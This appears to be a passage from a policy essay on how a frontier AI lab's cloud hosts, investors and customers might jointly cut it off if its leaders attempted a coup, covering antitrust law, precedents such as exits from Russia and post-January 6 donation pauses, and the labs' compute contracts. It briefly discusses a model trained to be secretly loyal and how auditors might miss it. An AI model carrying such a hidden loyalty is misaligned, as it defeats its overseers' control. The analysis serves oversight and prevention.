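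The Supreme Court narrowed the per se category in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A member of a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops sued after the cooperative expelled it without a hearing. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically. It reserved that treatment mainly for boycotts in which firms that dominate the market, or control something essential to competition, cut a competitor off from something it needs with no plausible gain in efficiency. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court added that the typical per se case involves powerful firms trying to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor.

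The four hosts nearly fit this description. Together they control most of the computing capacity that a frontier lab needs, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models that compete with the lab's. A lawyer for the lab could argue that the hosts had conspired to destroy a rival and were using the defense of democracy as a pretext. An agreement between one host and one investor would be legally safer, because the Court held in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule against group boycotts applies only to agreements among direct competitors.

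The lab's own wrongdoing might not excuse a joint refusal by the hosts either. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court ruled against the designers and said that even if the copying were unlawful, companies couldn't combine to police it themselves.

A good cause also failed to protect the lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In 1983 about 100 lawyers handled most of the court-appointed defence of poor defendants in Washington, DC. They agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, and about 90 percent of them stopped. Within about two weeks, with the courts close to breaking down, the city agreed to pay $35 an hour. This is evidence that competitors can withdraw together, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se and that the First Amendment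 did not protect it, because the lawyers were trying to raise their own pay.

The Court had been far more lenient in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, had boycotted white-owned shops from 1966 to demand equal treatment, and a state court had ordered boycotters to pay the shops more than a million dollars. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. The residents wanted political and social change and were not competing with the shops.

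Customers who drop a lab to stop a coup would look much like the residents of Port Gibson. Hosts would fall between those residents and the Washington lawyers. They would be giving up income, whereas the lawyers wanted more of it, but three of the hosts would also gain if a competitor were ruined. The Supreme Court hasn't decided a case in which dominant suppliers jointly cut off a customer to protect the constitution, so the hosts' counsel could not promise them that doing so would be legal.

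It is less clear how much this would matter in a crisis. A company convicted under the Sherman Act can be fined up to $100 million, individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and a victim can sue for three times its losses. But prosecutors are unlikely to charge companies that have just helped to stop a coup, and hosts that expected to lose everything if the coup succeeded would presumably take the risk. The law is a bigger obstacle to preparation, because the hosts would have to sign the penalty agreement described earlier before there was an emergency to excuse it.

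### Deciding separately

Each host can lawfully drop a customer on its own. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919) the Supreme Court recognised a company's general right to choose whom it deals with, and in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) it held that competitors don't break the Sherman Act merely by acting alike. If a newspaper exposes a lab's plot and four hosts separately cancel their contracts with the lab the next morning, they have probably done nothing illegal, even if each expected the others to do the same.

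The law therefore leaves room for hosts to withdraw publicly one after another, as in the sequential version of the four-host game, but less room for them to make promises about withdrawing. A host that announced "we will leave if our rivals do" might be inviting them to collude. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, can challenge such an invitation even if nobody accepts it.

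Knowing that others have received the same proposal can help companies act together, but a court may treat that knowledge as evidence of an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight as addressees, so each knew that the others had received it. The distributors imposed the restrictions, and the Court found a conspiracy without any direct evidence that they had spoken to one another.

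AI companies have already run into this problem. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that the exchange was part of an illegal agreement, though they don't object to any company slowing down by itself. The suit is only an allegation, but it shows that companies can be sued within days over alleged coordination that took place mostly in public.

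Hosts can probably share some information before deciding whether to withdraw. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them avoid fraudulent contracts. By analogy, one host might be allowed to warn the others that a lab was using its machines to attack government networks. Each host would face less legal risk if it then decided on its own and recorded its reasons.

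### What a government can change

An informal request from an official gives companies little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that even tacit approval would not have made the scheme legal.

If the president lawfully forbids all transactions with a lab, each host that stops serving it is obeying the law and needs no agreement with its rivals. A narrower measure, such as a supply-chain designation, binds fewer partners.

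Congress has also given the government an option between a request and an order. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors that serves national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to help companies coordinate medical supplies. The procedure involves public notice and meetings under government supervision, so it suits preparation better than a response within hours.

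Hosts may also lobby the government together, even for action that would hurt a competitor, under a doctrine named after *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). In the trial lawyers' case, the Court said the lawyers could lawfully ask the city for higher fees but could not refuse together to work until it paid. Four hosts could therefore jointly ask the president for an order against a lab, then wait for it. This is probably their safest form of joint action, unless the president already supports the lab's leaders.

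### Proposals for joint action

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work when they hear of the failure. The developers resume once they have analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, based on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor hired by several developers, and a legal requirement.

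"Coordinated Pausing" names antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to its pausing scheme and leaves the problem partly unsolved. An agreement among developers is the most exposed version, since competitors would be promising each other to hold back products. A legal requirement would avoid most of the problem, but a legislature would have to act first. Using a single auditor carries a risk between the two. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor, but if they all signed because the others had, a court might treat the contracts as a single agreement arranged through the auditor.

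*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives the hosts a larger part. It suggests that cloud companies could protect AI systems from theft, record who uses large amounts of computing, check customers' claims about their work, and help enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. Hosts can spot a large training run from how much computing a customer uses, without reading its data. Because the government would write the rules, each host would answer to a regulator and need no agreement with its competitors. However, the scheme depends on a regulator that is willing to act against the lab.

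Neither proposal has become law in the United States. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. The proposal would not have covered an American lab, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions a year later. On pausing, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Each company's promise covered only its own models, and none agreed to stop because another had found a danger.

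By July 2026, senior staff at several labs were describing the collective action problem themselves. In a statement that Huamani quotes, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support.

Two proposals in Congress would loosen antitrust law for AI companies. Schiff and Banks (2026) introduced one of them, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, in the Senate in July 2026. A one-page summary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes an affirmative defence that would cover developers only when they work together in good faith on certain AI security risks. Its leading example of such a risk is foreign companies copying American models. Developers could still be sued, and would then have to prove that they qualify for the defence.

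Latta's House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, goes further, with a full exemption that would also cover sharing information or help to coordinate delays that reduce AI security risks. It applies to any "non-Federal entities", which would include hosts. But its wording is about exchanging information and assistance, and would be hard to apply to a joint refusal to serve a customer.

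In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support legislation, arguing that companies avoid even legitimate cooperation when they are unsure of the law. Others think existing law gives companies enough room. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

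The Trump administration has been hostile too. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion about a slowdown, which would leave consumers with fewer new products. Asking to drop one customer that is attempting a coup is a much narrower request, and officials might well view it differently.

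Guidance looks more achievable than an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts on cooperation over AI safety. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what companies may do. One way is through *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days. Cloud hosts could ask the agencies about a plan for sharing warnings now, well before they have any warnings to share.

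### Whether auditors could give the signal

If partners all saw the same trustworthy warning, they could withdraw at the same time while acting separately. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, might seem to provide such a warning. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

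The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties.

The auditors' reports go to the audited company's own board committee. The accord doesn't require anyone to pass them on to hosts, investors or customers, so these partners would learn of a bad result only if the company or the auditor chose to tell them. The auditors will examine whether controls on the models work, not what the company's leaders intend. A good auditor might find a secret loyalty in a model, since that is a failure of alignment, but could easily miss a chief executive who uses an obedient model for an illegal purpose.

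Most of the main hosts haven't signed the accord. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Oracle didn't sign either. The main hosts that did sign are Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and so hosts Anthropic. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so they at least have somewhere to raise the antitrust question with an official whose view matters.

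A host could get the warning without joining the accord. Its own contract could require the lab's auditor to send it any finding of a serious control failure, and could allow it to suspend service at once after such a finding. If several hosts each negotiated the same clause, one report would reach them all at the same time and give each a legal right to suspend service. They would have to ask for the clause separately, because an agreement among them to demand it could itself lead to an antitrust suit.

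## Boycotts, divestment and corporate exits

A clause that lets a host suspend service is useful only if the host invokes it and keeps service suspended while a competitor takes the business. Companies, investors and political donors have often stopped dealing with someone whose conduct they objected to. Researchers have tracked several of these cases for years and found that participants' actions often differed from their announcements.

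### Companies that left Russia

Within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hundreds of Western companies announced that they were leaving Russia or suspending business there. Sanctions forced some of them to, but many could legally have stayed. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, kept a public list of what each company had done. In an interview carried by NBC Washington, he said that boards were watching the list, that chief executives kept telling him they wanted "the affirmation of others", and that the announcements then snowballed. He was describing the influence of his own work, but his account fits an assurance game, in which a public list shows each company that it won't be leaving alone.

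Researchers disagree about how many companies left Russia. Sonnenfeld, Ambati and colleagues (2023), in *Yale CELI List of Companies Leaving and Staying in Russia*, counted 1,028 companies as "fully leaving" in July 2023. Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, found that only 8.5 percent of companies based in the European Union and the G7 countries had divested at least one Russian subsidiary by the end of November 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* describes the dispute between the two teams as unusually bitter.

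Most of the gap between Evenett and Pisani's count and Yale's comes from how they define leaving. Evenett and Pisani started with 1,404 companies that owned 2,405 Russian subsidiaries, according to the University of St. Gallen (2023), and looked for confirmation that each company had disposed of at least one. Yale's researchers relied on what companies said. In August 2022 their list showed the Danish brewer Carlsberg as having left completely, although Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) could find no report that its Russian subsidiary, Baltika, had changed hands. A company that stops selling in Russia and spends two years looking for a buyer for its subsidiary could count as having left on Yale's list during that time, but not in Evenett and Pisani's study.

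The most current count comes from KSE Institute's *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026). KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, counts a company as having exited only when the sale or liquidation of its Russian business appears in an official register or a similar disclosure. By July 2026, 565 companies had done so. Another 1,373 had suspended business or announced that they would leave, and 2,362 were still operating. The percentage that have left depends heavily on which companies are in the total. For example, a fourth count, by the consulting firm Kept, covers only large businesses from countries that joined the sanctions. The Kyiv Independent reported Kept's figures in *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war*.

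| Count | Companies in the total | Share that had left |
|---|---|---|
| Evenett and Pisani, November 2022 | 1,404 EU and G7 companies with Russian subsidiaries | 8.5% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | About 4,300 companies, some with no office in Russia | 13.1% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | 1,646 groups with known Russian revenue | 34% |
| Kept, end of 2024 | Over 300 large businesses | 62% |

In KSE Institute's full database, 45 percent of companies had left or cut back. For a lab's hosts, this looser standard is more relevant than counting only full exits, because a host can suspend service without formally ending the relationship.

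Early figures slightly support the idea that companies with more to lose hold out longest, but the pattern didn't last. The 8.5 percent of firms that Evenett and Pisani counted as leaving Russia had earned 6.5 percent of the pre-tax profit of all the firms they studied, according to the Oman Observer's *Only 8.5% of Western firms have left Russia*. By July 2026, the 34 percent of groups that had exited accounted for 36 percent of the revenue that all 1,646 groups earned in Russia in 2021.

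Foreign companies' departures from Russia peaked in the first year of the war, before the Kremlin tightened the rules on selling or closing a foreign business, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Once bitten, twice shy* (2025). *Foreign Capital in Russia*, a study of the first two years, also attributes much of the slowdown to those rules. Only 18 companies completed an exit in the first half of 2026. Companies that waited to see what others would do therefore faced worse terms. A lab could put its partners in the same position if its contracts let it make leaving harder.

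Few of the companies that left Russia have gone back. After Donald Trump returned to the White House, Russian state media carried rumours that Western brands would soon return, but the economist Elina Rybakova told Novaya Gazeta Europe that "there will be no big return". So companies' withdrawals can last for years, at least when returning would mean buying back a business in a country that has become hostile.

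However, most of the businesses kept running under new owners. Of the 183 that Kept counted as leaving, 103 sold to Russian businesses, 40 sold to local managers and 17 left joint ventures to their Russian partners, so somebody else could carry on at least 160 of the businesses. Citigroup finally handed over its Russian bank in 2026 to Renaissance Capital, a Russian financial group, after Vladimir Putin signed an order allowing the sale. Renault sold its Moscow car factory to the city government in May 2022. By the end of that year, the factory had a Chinese carmaker as its new supplier and was assembling Chinese-designed cars under the Soviet-era name Moskvich.

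Leaving Russia was expensive. KSE Institute estimates that foreign companies have lost more than $170 billion through write-offs, seizures, court rulings and exit taxes. But some companies that stayed lost their businesses anyway. The Kyiv School of Economics' *80 companies left the Russian market in 2025* (2026) lists the insulation maker Rockwool and the packaging company CanPack among recent targets of seizure. Foreign companies' combined revenue in Russia held steady in 2025 at about $201 billion, while their net income fell by 41 percent. Russia's treatment of the companies that stayed gives cloud hosts reason to doubt any promise by a rogue lab to reward their loyalty.

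When a brewer left Russia, its brewery stayed behind, where it could be bought cheaply and run by a local manager. A cloud host that drops a lab keeps its data centres, so the lab has to find capacity elsewhere. A withdrawal by hosts would therefore do more damage than most of the exits from Russia did. Investors are much more like the brewer, because the lab keeps the money they have already put in.

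### Why selling shares takes no money from a company

Suppose an investor owns a tenth of a lab worth $100 billion and sells the stake for $10 billion. The buyer pays the investor, so the lab has as much money as before. The sale can hurt the lab only by lowering the price at which it issues new shares. If enough investors sell that the lab's value falls to $90 billion, and the lab then raises $5 billion, it has to give the new investors 5.3 percent of the company instead of 4.8 percent. The lab still gets its $5 billion, and the old shareholders own about half a percentage point less of the company than they otherwise would.

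Divestment may not lower a company's share price. The largest test is the campaign against apartheid in South Africa, in which about 150 American educational institutions had sold shares in companies with South African operations by the end of the 1980s. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' own decisions to leave the country had little discernible effect on the value of the banks and corporations involved, or on South Africa's financial markets.

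One reason was that South Africa made up only a small part of these companies' business. Another possible reason, quoted from the study in NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, is that shares and operations mainly moved to "more indifferent investors and countries". Universities that sold at close to the market price gave up very little, and the buyers paid very little extra. Backfilling is easiest with shares, because a buyer needs only money, whereas a replacement cloud host needs data centres. The study measured market prices, though, so it doesn't show whether the campaign helped end apartheid by isolating the government politically.

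Lenders did much more damage. In the summer of 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. By September the government had suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. The banks were withdrawing money that South Africa needed, much as depositors do in a bank run.

If selling shares has so little effect, a shareholder who objects to a company's conduct might do better to keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two choices in a model of polluting firms. Each firm can pay to become clean, and each investor gives other people's welfare a weight between 0 and 1.

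Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a firm does $150 million of harm and could prevent it for $100 million. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the firm would lose $100 if it cleaned up, while society would gain a net $50 million. A shareholder who cares about others only a thousandth as much as about themselves values that gain at $50,000, so they vote for the clean-up. In the model, a vote produces the best outcome for society whenever most investors care about others even slightly.

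Selling is much less effective. When responsible investors sell, the price falls a little and selfish investors buy more because the shares are cheaper, which partly undoes the pressure on the firm. Only investors who care a great deal think selling is worthwhile, and if even they wouldn't pay most of the clean-up cost on their own, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody sells. The model also assumes that investors can see each other's decisions and commit to them. If they can't, selling is even less effective.

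The same reasoning applies to customer boycotts. If customers left an AI lab while computing capacity was short, the lab could sell the freed capacity to others who had been waiting for it. The boycott would then hurt the lab only to the extent that those customers paid less or bought less than the ones who left.

Voting's advantage over exit depends on two assumptions that might not hold for a rogue lab. The first is that most investors are not purely selfish. If they are, a vote changes nothing, and Broccardo and colleagues find that exit is more effective, though neither strategy generally achieves the best outcome. The second is that the vote is binding, but leaders who are about to overthrow a government may not feel bound by a shareholder resolution. Outside investors in a lab may also have few votes. They would have more effect by refusing to buy new shares than by selling old ones,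 because a refusal leaves the lab without the money unless somebody else provides it.

### Campaign donations after the attack on the Capitol

On 6 January 2021, a crowd stormed the United States Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Donald Trump's election defeat. The same day, 147 Republican members of Congress voted against certifying the result. Many large companies had been giving these members money through *political action committees* (PACs), which collect donations from a company's staff and pass them on to candidates. Over the next few weeks, many of these companies announced that they would stop. They were objecting to an attempt to keep power illegitimately, so their motive was unusually close to that of partners withdrawing from a rogue lab.

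Li and DiSalvo (2022), in *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, studied 280 Fortune 500 companies whose PACs had previously given to the members of Congress who objected to certifying the 2020 presidential election. Thirty-six pledged to stop giving to the objectors, and 87 paused all their federal donations. The other 157, more than half, made no public commitment, although the donations at stake were small, since a company's PAC may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election.

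Nearly all the companies that had pledged to stop giving specifically to the objectors were still refusing to do so in the third quarter of 2021, and they didn't systematically send money by other routes. Companies that had paused all donations avoided the objectors in the first quarter, then gradually resumed giving to them, which for most didn't break their pledge because they had promised only a pause.

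Records covering a longer period are less encouraging. The advocacy group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) tracked a larger set of companies and trade groups, including many that had promised only to review their giving. *Corporations have given over $100 million to the Sedition Caucus* (2024) and *Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy* (2025) contain CREW's later counts.

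| Date | Pledgers that had not resumed giving | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 101 of 231 | 44% |
| January 2023 | 65 of 231 | 28% |
| Mid-2024 | 37 of 249 | 15% |
| 2025 | 15 of nearly 250 | 6% |

Microsoft and Amazon, two of a rogue lab's likely hosts, appear in these records. Microsoft is among the 28 companies that went back on their pledges between January 2023 and the 2024 count. By then, its PAC had given $102,500 to 36 lawmakers on CREW's list, and Amazon's had given $139,500, also to 36. The list also includes some lawmakers who weren't in Congress in January 2021.

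CREW counts a company as having resumed after a single donation, even if it gives much less than before, which makes the collapse look more complete than it was. *For Reputation's Sake* (Cohen 2025) compared the amounts that Fortune 500 PACs gave to objectors and to other members of Congress, and found a "sharp but declining penalty" across the 2022 and 2024 election cycles. Companies that had pledged to stop giving made the largest cuts, but most of the other large companies also gave less. Some partners might likewise do less business with a lab without announcing it.

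Companies that pledged to stop donating to election objectors seem to have held out longest when they had little to lose. A Politico analysis, described in Truthout's *Companies That Pledged to Stop Giving to Election Objectors*, found that those that hadn't resumed donating after two years were mostly ones that had rarely given in the first place. *Principled Pragmatism* (Meli and Gawehns, 2025) found that donations to lawmakers who had backed the stolen-election claims fell significantly in 2021 and 2022, but that companies continued to give more to party leaders and members of key committees. Mike Johnson, one of the objectors, received about $480,000 from corporate PACs in 2022 and more than $1.9 million in 2024, after he became Speaker of the House in October 2023.

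A rogue lab's partners would face the same temptation, probably a stronger one. The closer the lab came to controlling a government, the more its goodwill would be worth, so partners might return just when their absence mattered most. *Contributions as Usual*, another analysis of Fortune 500 donations, found that larger government contractors were less likely to keep their distance from the objectors. All four main hosts sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

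The objectors could also replace some of the money. Li and DiSalvo estimate that the 36 targeted pledges, if they had held through 2022, would have cost the average objector about $48,000 over the two-year election cycle. In 2021, objectors relied more on small individual donors and on PACs from conservative industries such as farming, which may have made up the loss. Some of the new donors presumably gave because they approved of what the objectors had done. In sanctions terms, they were closer to black knights, who support a target for political reasons, than to profit-seeking sanctions busters. A lab with a political following might find similar supporters.

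Public opinion also split by party. Nine in ten Democratic voters condemned the attack as a threat to democracy, compared with one in four Republicans. Li and DiSalvo found that companies with more Democratic-leaning staff, PAC managers and Twitter followers were more likely to single out the objectors. If a lab's leaders presented their seizure of power as the defence of one party's cause, its partners might not agree that it was illegitimate, and each would face different demands from its own staff and customers. That could weaken a withdrawal.

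### Law firms under threat of retaliation

Republican politicians threatened revenge on companies that had cut off the objectors, but ProPublica noted that it wasn't clear what form the revenge would take. President Trump's threats against large law firms in 2025 were much more specific. He issued a series of executive orders punishing firms for their connections with his opponents or for cases they had taken. The orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances and keep them out of federal buildings, and they required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The orders also threatened the government contracts of the firms' clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*.

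The threat to clients did the most to weaken the firms' solidarity. A company with federal contracts had a reason to leave a targeted firm, and any rival could offer to take it on. If the big firms had all refused to deal with the president or to take each other's clients, he would have had much less to threaten them with. But each firm could gain by staying quiet while he attacked another.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over the executive orders targeting them. A court temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie the day after the firm filed. Eight days later, Paul Weiss, another targeted firm, settled with the president and promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that both sides supported. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues he had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but that some had instead aggressively solicited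 its clients and tried to recruit its lawyers. Karp had reason to stress this because he was defending an unpopular settlement, but the behaviour he described is what one would expect from backfilling.

Eight more firms then made deals, although none faced an order of its own: Skadden, Milbank, Willkie Farr, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader. Each promised $100 million or $125 million of free work, far more than Paul Weiss had. Several are larger than Paul Weiss, which may explain the difference, but the difference also fits the theory of divide-and-conquer offers, in which later signers have less bargaining power.

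More than 500 law firms signed a brief backing Perkins Coie in April 2025, but none of the 20 firms with the highest revenue did. Those 20 had the most to lose, and their support would probably have counted for most.

All four firms that fought the orders in court won, as States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* records, and four different judges held the orders unconstitutional in 2025. The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in March 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders* described as a big win for the firms, but then changed its mind. Later that month the firms urged the appeals court to uphold the rulings, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reported. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, describes the 14 May hearing before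 three appeal judges.

Whether settling was a mistake is less clear. The legal commentator David Lat said in mid-2026 that the firms that settled hadn't fared so badly (Masnick, 2026, *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*). Masnick, who is scathing about the settlements, adds that they had since led to new disputes with the president. He also cites Lat's finding that the biggest firms are mostly missing from court challenges to the administration's policies, so the threats seem to have changed the behaviour of firms that never received an order.

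Smaller firms have taken on much of that work. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* attributes this to their being less afraid of retribution. In this case, backfilling weakened the president's threat, because clients the big firms avoided could still find a lawyer. A small firm can handle a lawsuit with a few good lawyers, but small cloud companies couldn't easily supply the whole data centres that a rogue lab's frontier model would need.

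A host that considered dropping a lab with powerful friends in government would be in much the same position as these law firms. It could lose federal contracts, and competitors could take customers who were afraid to be associated with it. The courts might also help hosts less than they helped the law firms, which could resist because judges ruled quickly and the government mostly obeyed. If a lab's leaders were powerful enough to direct the government's retaliation, they might ignore the rulings.

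## What contracts and filings show about the labs' partners

Large law firms had more business at risk than small ones, and fewer of them resisted. How much business AI labs' partners have at risk became much clearer when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and filed a Form S-1, the registration statement required before such a sale in the United States. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI has made no public filing, so outsiders know about its contracts mostly from its suppliers.

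### What the labs have promised to pay

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has about $71 billion. The table shows the labs' largest contracts with the four main hosts and with SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Lab and host | Sum | Period | When the lab may leave | When the host may leave |
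|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | As above for Microsoft, or for some undelivered capacity | Undisclosed |
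| Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after January or March 2027 | The same |
| OpenAI and Oracle | About $300 billion | Reportedly about five years | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion | Agreed in October 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI and Amazon | About $138 billion | Agreed in November 2025 and February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

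*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the three minimums as amended, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the exit terms as they stood in the first version of the S-1. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with the two labs at a total of $248 billion, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

Adding up the column of sums would be misleading, because some are minimums Anthropic must pay, one is a ceiling, and OpenAI's are face values with unknown conditions. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases is about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but leaves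 this estimate out of its table of commitments.

### Who is free to leave

Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of usage", according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. If Anthropic promised a host at least 100 and used computing worth only 60, it would still owe the full 100.

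This protects the host's income only while the host keeps supplying the lab because, as Sean notes, the lab pays only as hosts deliver the capacity. Investors who call these contracts "non-cancelable" are describing what Anthropic owes, and the word doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the machines.

Anthropic can escape the minimums if the host commits a *material breach*, a failure serious enough to defeat much of the contract's purpose, and leaves it *uncured*, meaning it doesn't fix the problem after a warning. Contracts often allow about 30 days for this. The clause covers misconduct by the host, so it doesn't show what the host may do about misconduct by Anthropic. Contracts of this size usually give each side some way out if the other breaks its promises, but the cloud contracts are not among the 33 exhibits listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn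 chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed. It warns investors that suppliers might curtail, reprice or terminate its computing, but companies list remote risks in a prospectus too, so the warning is only weak evidence that hosts have a right to do so.

While Microsoft delivers, Anthropic has little to gain by moving work to a competitor, since it would still owe Microsoft the contract minimums. If Microsoft stopped delivering without a legal ground, it would probably be in material breach, and Anthropic could end the contract. That would free about $6.9 billion a year, which Anthropic could offer to Microsoft's competitors to backfill the lost capacity.

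SpaceX's contracts are the only ones in the table whose terms for both sides are public. Either company can leave on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May. If Anthropic's leaders had begun an attempt to seize power in December 2026, SpaceX would have had no routine way out for about four months. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, a 90-day notice period also gives the lab another $9.3 billion of computing. That delay would be tolerable if a takeover lasted years, but SpaceX's withdrawal would come too late to stop one that lasted days.

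Some suppliers have even less freedom. Broadcom leases Anthropic equipment under agreements worth about $161.2 billion, and neither company can cancel them unless the other defaults, according to KSL. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". At least some breaches would therefore make this credit more expensive without ending it.

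### Whether an attempted seizure would count as a breach

A lab's main duty to its cloud host is to pay. Leaders who paid their bills on time while planning a coup might not break that part of the contract, so the host would probably have to rely on its acceptable-use rules. Cloud companies' standard terms forbid illegal activity and let them suspend a dangerous customer quickly. But a customer that spends $110 billion negotiates its own terms, and the public can't see which standard terms remain in the contract.

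If the lab used the host's machines to break into government networks, a ban on illegal use would clearly apply. The host would find it much harder to name the clause that a chief executive had broken by training a model to be secretly loyal. It might also be unable to prove that the training was happening, and a cure period could give the lab several more weeks to finish.

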